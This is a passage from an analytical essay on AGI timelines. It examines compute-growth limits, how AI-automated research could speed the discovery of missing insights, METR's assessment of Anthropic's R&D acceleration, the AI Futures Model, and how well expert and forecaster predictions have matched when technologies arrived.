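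How much the first AGI inherits also depends on whether the missing piece is an addition to LLM training or a replacement for it. With an addition, the AGI would start with all of the LLM's knowledge. A replacement, such as Byrnes's brain-like recipe, would inherit the chips and could use the same internet text, but it would start with no knowledge and have to learn to read first. Tyre's jump within days therefore fits better with a view like Ruthenis's, in which the missing piece is a modest change to current models, than with the view that AGI needs a quite different design.

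### When computing power grows more slowly

Both of Tyre's cases would change if computing power stopped growing at its recent rate. Another participant in the discussion expected the money for such rapid growth to run out between 2027 and 2029 unless AGI arrived first. Computing power would grow about a third as fast from around 2028–2030, and improvements in algorithms would slow soon afterward, because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

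The figures from 2026 mostly support this forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Leading companies can outgrow the world only by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they keep growing a third faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, to sustain fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from a base of perhaps a trillion dollars.

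Banks expect nothing like that. According to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, JPMorgan's analysts think AI-related capital spending will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and level off in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* reports that UBS forecasts $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. There are also physical limits. The rating agency Moody's found that customers had already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Connecting to the electricity grid can take up to ten years in parts of Europe.

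Very large data centres are being built faster than Epoch AI once expected. In an essay on lead times, it estimated that one would take two to three years to build and that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power would add about a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to 2035. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

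Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, so chips added in that year make up about 62% (1.6/2.6) of the total. If spending stayed level from now on, chips delivered 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and nobody retired old ones, the total would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. The annual growth factor would then slowly approach 1.3.

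This could make a large difference in Tyre's first case. Suppose that current methods are enough but need a thousand times more computing power, roughly the increase Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected for the largest models by the end of the decade. That would take five years if computing power grew fourfold a year, and 17 years if it grew 1.5-fold. At the slower rate, AGI might not arrive until the 2040s even if no insight is missing. More efficient software would shorten the wait. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, much faster than the computing power behind it.

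The second case depends less on growth. If growth slowed, researchers could run fewer large experiments than they otherwise would, so the missing idea might take longer to find. But the chips already in data centres would still be available when somebody found it. Laboratories would also have a stronger reason to look, since Alexander expects them to try other paradigms seriously only when scaling up LLMs is no longer worthwhile. However, investors might leave first. UBS says it would reconsider its spending forecasts if ever larger investments failed to improve what AI can do, and a laboratory with a promising idea might then struggle to pay for a large test. Byrnes would hardly change his forecast, because he thinks a few chips are enough.

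If growth in computing power slowed before AGI arrived, it would also seem more likely that current methods are missing something, because their best chance of reaching AGI is while computing power is still growing fast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are sufficient, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if they are and a 20% chance if they aren't. The chance of reaching the end of 2032 without AGI is then 40% if current methods are sufficient and 80% if they aren't. If that happens, the probability that they are sufficient falls from a half to a third.

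## How AI that does AI research changes the wait

AI systems that are far from general intelligence can still shorten the wait for AGI. If they write code, run experiments or suggest ideas well enough to help researchers find the missing insights faster, closing the same gap in design will take fewer years. So even if sceptics are right that LLMs lack something essential, AGI could arrive sooner than they expect.

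The constant-rate calculation assumed one insight every nine years. Suppose that the rate starts there and then grows continuously:

λ(t) = λ_0 · e^(gt)

Here λ_0 is 1/9 per year and *g* is the growth rate. The expected number of discoveries in *t* years is the area under this curve:

Λ = λ_0 · (e^(gt) − 1) / g

The chance of finding *k* insights in sequence has the same form as before, with Λ in place of λt:

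P(all k found) = 1 − e^(−Λ) · [1 + Λ + Λ²/2! + … + Λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If *g* is 0.2, or 20% a year, the expected number of discoveries in ten years is about 3.55, compared with 1.11 at the constant rate. Since e^(−3.55) is about 0.029, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. For at least five, the bracket adds up to about 24.9, so the chance is about 28%.

| Insights missing | Found in 10 years at a constant rate | If the rate doubles now and stays there | If the rate grows 20% a year |
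|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 28% |

The 20% is an assumption. Nobody has measured how fast insights are arriving or how much AI has changed that rate. If the rate grows by 10% a year instead, the chance of finding all five falls to 4.5%. Growth also shortens long waits far more than short ones, because the rate takes time to build up. At 20% a year, the median wait for five insights drops from 42 years to about 11, but the wait for one drops only from about six years to four. So automated research should most change the forecasts of people who think many ideas are missing.

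### How much AI already speeds up research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate calls for some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over 26% of the work without using any staff time and the rest went no faster, the same staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as much.

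The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company's scores on an index of capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that overall progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Applying that share to the 1.9 figure gives a speedup due to AI of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

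METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a big research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted so long. If they are right, research itself must have sped up more than overall progress has. By one rough estimate, better algorithms account for two-fifths of progress, and more spending and better chips account for the rest. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve 3.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

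There are good reasons to treat the finding as provisional. Infobae reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic has not released. But he also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't reading its own view into the data.

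Epoch AI has a different explanation for an earlier speedup across the industry. On three of its four measures, progress since 2023 fits best as two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a much flatter one for other models. The acceleration would then come from people inventing reasoning models and would not require AI to have done any research. This explains the speedup after 2024 well, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's more recent one, because METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025 already included the first reasoning models.

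Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a gain in individual productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

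METR (2026) also shows how a large gain in coding can shrink to a modest gain in research. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, if AI multiplies the amount of code by *M*, coding takes up a share β of researchers' time, and nothing else improves, research output rises by

U = M^β

If researchers spend half their time coding, eight times as much code raises their research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A tenfold gain in output would take a hundred times as much code.

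### Automated searches for better recipes

None of those figures separates new insights from faster routine work. Experiments in which AI looks for a better recipe come closer to isolating new insights, and their gains have been small so far.

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It made one component of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Because that component accounts for only part of the work, total training time fell by 1%.

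ASI-Arch, another system from 2025, searched directly for architectures. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a form of attention that uses less compute and carries a fixed-size state, as a recurrent network does. Its developers counted 106 designs that improved on human ones. But the networks were small and the gains on standard tests were slight, so the results may not hold for large models.

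Prime Intellect's trial on the nanoGPT speedrun produced a 2% gain. It had the clearest comparison because the agents had to beat a record that skilled people had already worked hard to lower.

These systems can do the work of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But in every search described here, people chose the starting design and defined the score to be improved. None of these searches has yet produced an advance comparable to the transformer.

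### Demski's argument that limited AI is enough

Abram Demski thinks LLMs may not need to produce such an idea themselves. In his 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen, he argued that LLMs could keep some basic limitations and still become good enough to "take the wheel" in the effort to remove them. They need to keep improving only at the skills AI research uses most, chiefly programming and long tasks, which laboratories are already concentrating on. As AI takes over the laborious parts, engineers have more time to think creatively. Advances as large as training on human feedback or reasoning models would then come faster and faster, and abilities that had lagged behind could catch up later.

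This is a strong argument for an early date because it works even if LLMs are never very creative, provided that laborious work is what slows creative people down.

Benson-Tilsen denied that it is. He agreed that AI could speed up the search for AGI, but thought a speedup of much more than twofold was unlikely. The ideas he has in mind take long immersion in a problem. Most researchers never have such an idea, a lucky few have one, and only the greatest have several, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many of them. He also thought that the leading companies were not working on those ideas, in which case speeding up their work would hardly matter.

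The claim that conceptual work has to happen in sequence can be put as a formula. If a share *s* of a project is thinking that AI cannot speed up, and AI does everything else *m* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If *s* is one half and *m* is 8, the project goes 1.8 times as fast, and the speedup never exceeds 2 however large *m* becomes. Cobb-Douglas gave 2.8 for the same inputs because it lets extra code make up for some of the missing thought, for instance when researchers test an idea instead of arguing about it.

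Even if AI can only double the rate of new insights, there is an 89% chance of finding a single missing insight within ten years, assuming the old rate was one every nine years. The limit matters much more if five insights are missing, which is closer to what Benson-Tilsen believes. The 3-SAT algorithm also gives a reason to doubt the limit, because it shows that AI can now do some conceptual work that experts had failed to do. However, nobody has stated the problem of AGI nearly as precisely as the 3-SAT problem.

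Computing power may limit AI research more than thinking does. In an online exchange in early 2025, one sceptic argued that laboratories' chips are always busy, so ten times as many engineers, human or artificial, could not run ten times as many experiments. Small experiments would not help much, because many tricks stop working at larger scale or interfere with tricks already in use. Laboratories would still rely on the judgement of a few senior researchers to choose which ideas to test in big training runs. The sceptic concluded that AI short of AGI might at most double the speed of AI research.

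The main reply was that good engineers also make each experiment need less compute, so more labour does get more experiments out of a fixed supply of chips. The sceptic's ceiling looks low now, since METR's estimate for Anthropic already implies that AI has sped up *overall* progress by a factor of about 1.7, including the part that comes from more chips. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following year, but it was not confident of this, having changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

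The objection that has held up best is that AI is strongest where answers are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided that the work is easy to check and needs little new thinking. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), people inside Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

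Whether this matters depends on which insight is missing. AI can search quickly for a recipe that predicts text with less error, because a better one improves the score within hours. A recipe for learning a job over six months may take six months to test, and a researcher might not recognise a crude version of it as progress. AI could therefore greatly speed up the search for efficient recipes while hardly speeding up the search for the kind of idea that sceptics say is missing. Demski's argument depends on the speedup carrying over from the first search to the second. Reasoning models are some evidence that it can, since training on checkable problems also improved models at other tasks.

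### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to forecast how research automation affects when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised it several times since December 2025. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used to train the leading AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute rises, AI gets better at coding and at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. Both improvements speed up software progress, which raises effective compute again. Diminishing returns and a limited supply of chips for experiments slow this cycle.

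The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers unnecessary. The group then forecasts an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a strict version of AGI.

To date the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project in August 2026 relied mostly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the level needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months:

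months needed = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

That points to about May 2028. Kokotajlo's inputs are informed guesses, based partly on the same kind of staff survey that METR distrusts. But two other methods, which used time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates.

What happens after full automation depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months, and the total never exceeds 20 months however many follow. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five take nearly four years. The original version of AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with the settings of another of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave a median ratio of 1.2 when only research taste improved, but the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.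 The August version also accounts for the need to train a new AI model before a company benefits from better software, which makes the very fastest outcomes less likely.

METR's findings on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. As recently as January, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed Kokotajlo's median for AGI as December 2030.

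Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, and these had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

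Filtering the simulations this way is reasonable if the model is sound and reality happened to follow one of its faster paths. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, and if so, its fastest simulations may be no better a guide than the rest. The forecasters looked for their mistakes but reached no strong conclusions. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason for the revision.

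Like Cotra's model, this one has no separate term for an insight that computing power can't replace. The forecasters have mostly allowed for unknown obstacles by adjusting the results by hand, though Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. That month, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for such obstacles. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence.

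Kokotajlo gives a reason similar to Demski's for not worrying more about a missing insight. AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that continual learning and data efficiency are especially plausible limitations of current AI, and that he would not be very surprised if the field had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either. But he doubts that automating AI research requires solving them, because a company could pool what all its deployed agents learn, give the agents huge files of notes and update their weights regularly. He expects the new paradigms to follow soon after research speeds up.

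Someone who thinks that one insight is missing could add the wait for it to the model's dates. The length of that wait depends on whether AI needs the insight to automate research. If AI can fully automate research without it, and research then goes ten times as fast, a search that would have averaged nine years at the old rate has a median of about seven and a half months. If full automation requires the insight, only today's partial speedup applies to the search. Assuming that speedup doubles the old rate, the median wait is a little over three years, with a one-in-nine chance that it lasts more than ten years.

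## Whether experts' sense of distance has predicted arrival

Step 2 of the argument is that a technology far from current designs will take a long time to reach. We can partly test this against past cases, because experts have often judged a technology to be near or far away, and in many cases we now know when it arrived.

### Things that came early

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright went home discouraged from their glider trials. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's recollection that they "considered the progress made and the distance yet to go" and judged the experiments a failure. He predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Less than two and a half years later, they flew a powered aeroplane.

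The Wright brothers' glider had produced too little lift, and in August they didn't know why. That autumn they built a six-foot wind tunnel in their bicycle shop, tested more than 200 wing shapes in a little over two months, and found that the published figures for calculating lift were wrong. So a good part of the distance Wilbur had seen came from this error, which they corrected in one winter.

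The physicist Ernest Rutherford told the British Association in September 1933 that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited this judgement to the methods and knowledge of the time. He was right about the reactions he was discussing, which were set off by proton beams and used far more energy than they released. Wattenberg (1993) writes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that the physicist Leo Szilard took the remark as a personal challenge. That month Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus frees more neutrons to hit others. Enrico Fermi had one running in Chicago nine years after Rutherford's speech.

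Fermi himself had been doubtful. In 1939, after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split, Szilard sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask him about chain reactions. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which promotes a book about the dangers of AI, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and then explained that there was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Anyone who heard only the word "remote" would have planned badly. But one success doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, and Fermi took the chance seriously enough to investigate it. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes the two men working together at Columbia University in 1939–40 to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible.

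Forecasts for computer Go became much shorter as the field advanced, but they were still too long. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had developed the tree search that made Go programs strong, guessed maybe ten years. His program Crazy Stone had just beaten a leading professional, but only with a four-stone head start, and nobody had yet published a deep network that could predict experts' moves well. AlphaGo beat a professional on equal terms about a year and a half later.

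### Things that seemed near

The founders of AI made the opposite mistake. In their 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, they expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation.

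These forecasters were the leading experts on AI. Simon and Newell's program had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famously difficult work of logic. Things a small child can do, such as recognising a cup or following a conversation, turned out to be much harder to program. People do them so easily that nobody had noticed how much they involve, so it was natural to expect that a machine capable of logic would soon manage them too.

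Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion power within two decades. In December 2022, an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and there is still no commercial fusion power plant. Physicists had understood the basic reaction since the 1930s, so the delay had little to do with a missing principle. It was partly due to a lack of money. In 1976, American government planners projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, and none at all below a certain level of spending.

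In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton then conceded that he had been wrong about the timing and had spoken too broadly, since he had meant only the reading of scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so software that reads scans well doesn't replace them.

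Whether forecasts about driverless cars were right depends on what counts as arrival. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that he hoped his elder son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, at the end of 2024. But Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. If a driverless taxi in a mapped part of a city is enough, Urmson's date was about a year too early. No company yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, and Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in October 2025 that the problem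 was nowhere near solved.

In all these cases, people judged the distance by the obstacles they could see. Wilbur Wright knew that his glider wouldn't lift, but not that the cause was a wrong number in his calculations. Simon had seen a program prove theorems and didn't realise how much computation it takes to recognise a cup. Distances judged this way can be too long or too short, and AI researchers today have no obvious way to tell which way theirs err.

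### Why lists of famous forecasts mislead

Both lists consist of surprises, because people don't retell forecasts that came true. Suppose experts call 1,000 technologies remote, and 20 arrive within ten years. A writer could fill a chapter with those 20 stories, although the experts were right 98% of the time. Plenty of people in 1901 must have thought that nobody would reach the Moon within fifty years, but they don't get quoted. People also overlook optimists who were right. Discussions of overconfident timelines rarely mention President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade, for example.

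To test step 2, a forecaster needs the probability

P(arrives soon | experts call it remote)

which is the number of "remote" things that came soon divided by the number of all the things experts called remote. The anecdotes supply a few examples for the top of that fraction and nothing for the bottom.

Retellings also make the forecasts look worse than they were. Orville later remembered Wilbur's prediction as "not within a thousand years", but Wilbur said in a 1908 speech, quoted by Great Aviation Quotes, that he had told Orville flight would take fifty. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported two days after Rutherford's speech that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy "to be moonshine", and left out his qualification. Writers who mock Hinton often say, wrongly, that he predicted the end of all radiology jobs by 2021.

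A better method is to choose a set of technologies and go through the whole record of each. AI Impacts did this for sudden jumps in performance, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. A jump in computer chess in 2007 was equal to a little over five years. The study, completed in 2020, covered 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of aircraft, and found ten events equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. The most extreme was the first atomic bombs, which increased the energy per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous pace would have. The ten also included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a new kind of superconductor in 1987. Such jumps are probably rarer than these results suggest, because the study included many trends where somebody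 had already suggested there was one.

This is good evidence against expecting AI's abilities to leap ahead overnight. It is weaker evidence for step 2, because AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. For example, it doesn't count the change from no powered aeroplanes to one in 1903 as a jump. AI Impacts argues that if a new kind of thing matters when it first appears, some broader measure that people were already tracking should jump too. The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds and didn't change transport statistics, but Wilbur had still been wrong about the date. Experts can be badly surprised by *when* something arrives even if its effects build up gradually, so the rarity of jumps doesn't show that distant things take long to reach.

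### What researchers say about distance

The most widely cited evidence that AI researchers accept step 1 comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, written between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The vast majority also said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, and most thought AI would need to make heavy use of older, symbolic methods as well, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

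The question behind the 76% covered every current approach, though people often quote the figure as if it were only about LLMs. The broader scope makes the result more striking. But AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer. Only 31% took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and the report warned that this group was self-selected. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI may similarly have been more likely to answer the questions about it. The respondents also answered more than a year before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

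The main problem with using the survey in a forecast is that its answers contain no dates. Someone who expected laboratories to add one new idea in 2027 and have AGI in 2028 should have ticked "very unlikely", as should someone who expected AGI in 2150. Hassabis, who gives even odds that one or two breakthroughs are missing, would fall on the border between the two halves of the scale.

### What forecasters say about time

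Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates from the institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. This is a demanding standard, since a system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but not nearly every teacher would fail it.

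The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. *If* it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median of 2047. News reports tend to drop the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would not reach one half until about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions.)

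Such dates are sensitive to how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than the 2060 forecast in the previous year's survey. Researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind.

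Anthropic's August 2026 survey comes closest to asking the same people about both distance and time. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's responding staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a second poll in September, the public's figure was 44%.

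The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. So people with similar views of how far AI has come can disagree widely about how soon it will reach a given ability.

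TecnoAndroid argues that if inside knowledge explained the gap, the staff should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. That is a reasonable inference, but insiders may know more about the rate of improvement than about the current level, since they see each new model before its release. They also own shares or hold jobs whose value depends on what people expect from AI. Experience with AI accounts for part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff.

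### Forecasts on the record

Forecasts registered in advance reduce the selection problem, because both the misses and the hits stay on record. Recent forecasts of this kind about AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

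Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI had solved one within ten months of the report and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis within about a year. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years works out as

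1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

for the first year. The experts thought the result more likely than not, but had no reason to expect it nearly so soon.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

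Two things limit what we can conclude from these misses. First, they all concern tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest, whereas the institute's definition of AGI includes much work that is hard to check. Second, forecasters who expected very fast progress have also missed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which didn't happen across the software industry. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code in September, a year after the end of the period he gave.

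Even so, a panel repeatedly surprised by how early things arrive should probably forecast earlier dates, and this one has changed its views only a little. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity. Superforecasters' ratings rose about twice as much.

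### Dates from people who expect new ideas

If step 2 were right, people who think AGI needs something beyond today's methods should predict that it is far off. The best-known of them give estimates ranging from two years to more than twenty.

| Person | Date of statement | What they said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| François Chollet | August 2025 | About five years, down from ten | About 2030 |
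| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to twenty years | 2030–2045 |
| Yann LeCun | December 2025 | Five to ten years at best, perhaps twenty or more | 2030–2035, or after 2045 |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 | Offered a bet against AGI by the end of 2029 | 2030 or later |

They are not all forecasting the same thing. Hassabis means a system with every cognitive ability people have. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, cares about how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Sutskever was talking about a system that can learn as well as a person and would then surpass people. LeCun, who dislikes the term AGI, was asked about human-level intelligence. His longer figure applies if researchers hit an obstacle nobody has seen yet, which he considers quite likely because it has happened so often in the history of AI.

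Marcus has been more willing to say when AGI won't arrive than when it will. After Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that there wouldn't be. In late 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list includes writing an excellent book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Both bets are against very short timelines, and Marcus could win them even if AGI arrived in 2031.

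Apart from LeCun's pessimistic case and Marcus's open-ended one, every date in the table is earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050. The views of these five therefore don't support the inference from "current AI lacks something essential" to "AGI is decades away". Their dates also change quickly. In January 2026, Hassabis was still saying that AGI was five to ten years away.

But they are an unusual group. Hassabis works for a company that sells AI, and Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have each founded a company to pursue his own approach. A founder who told investors that the missing idea was thirty years away would struggle to raise money, so researchers who believe that are less likely to run laboratories and give interviews. The 76% in the AAAI survey were mostly academics without that incentive, and it would be useful to know what dates they had in mind.
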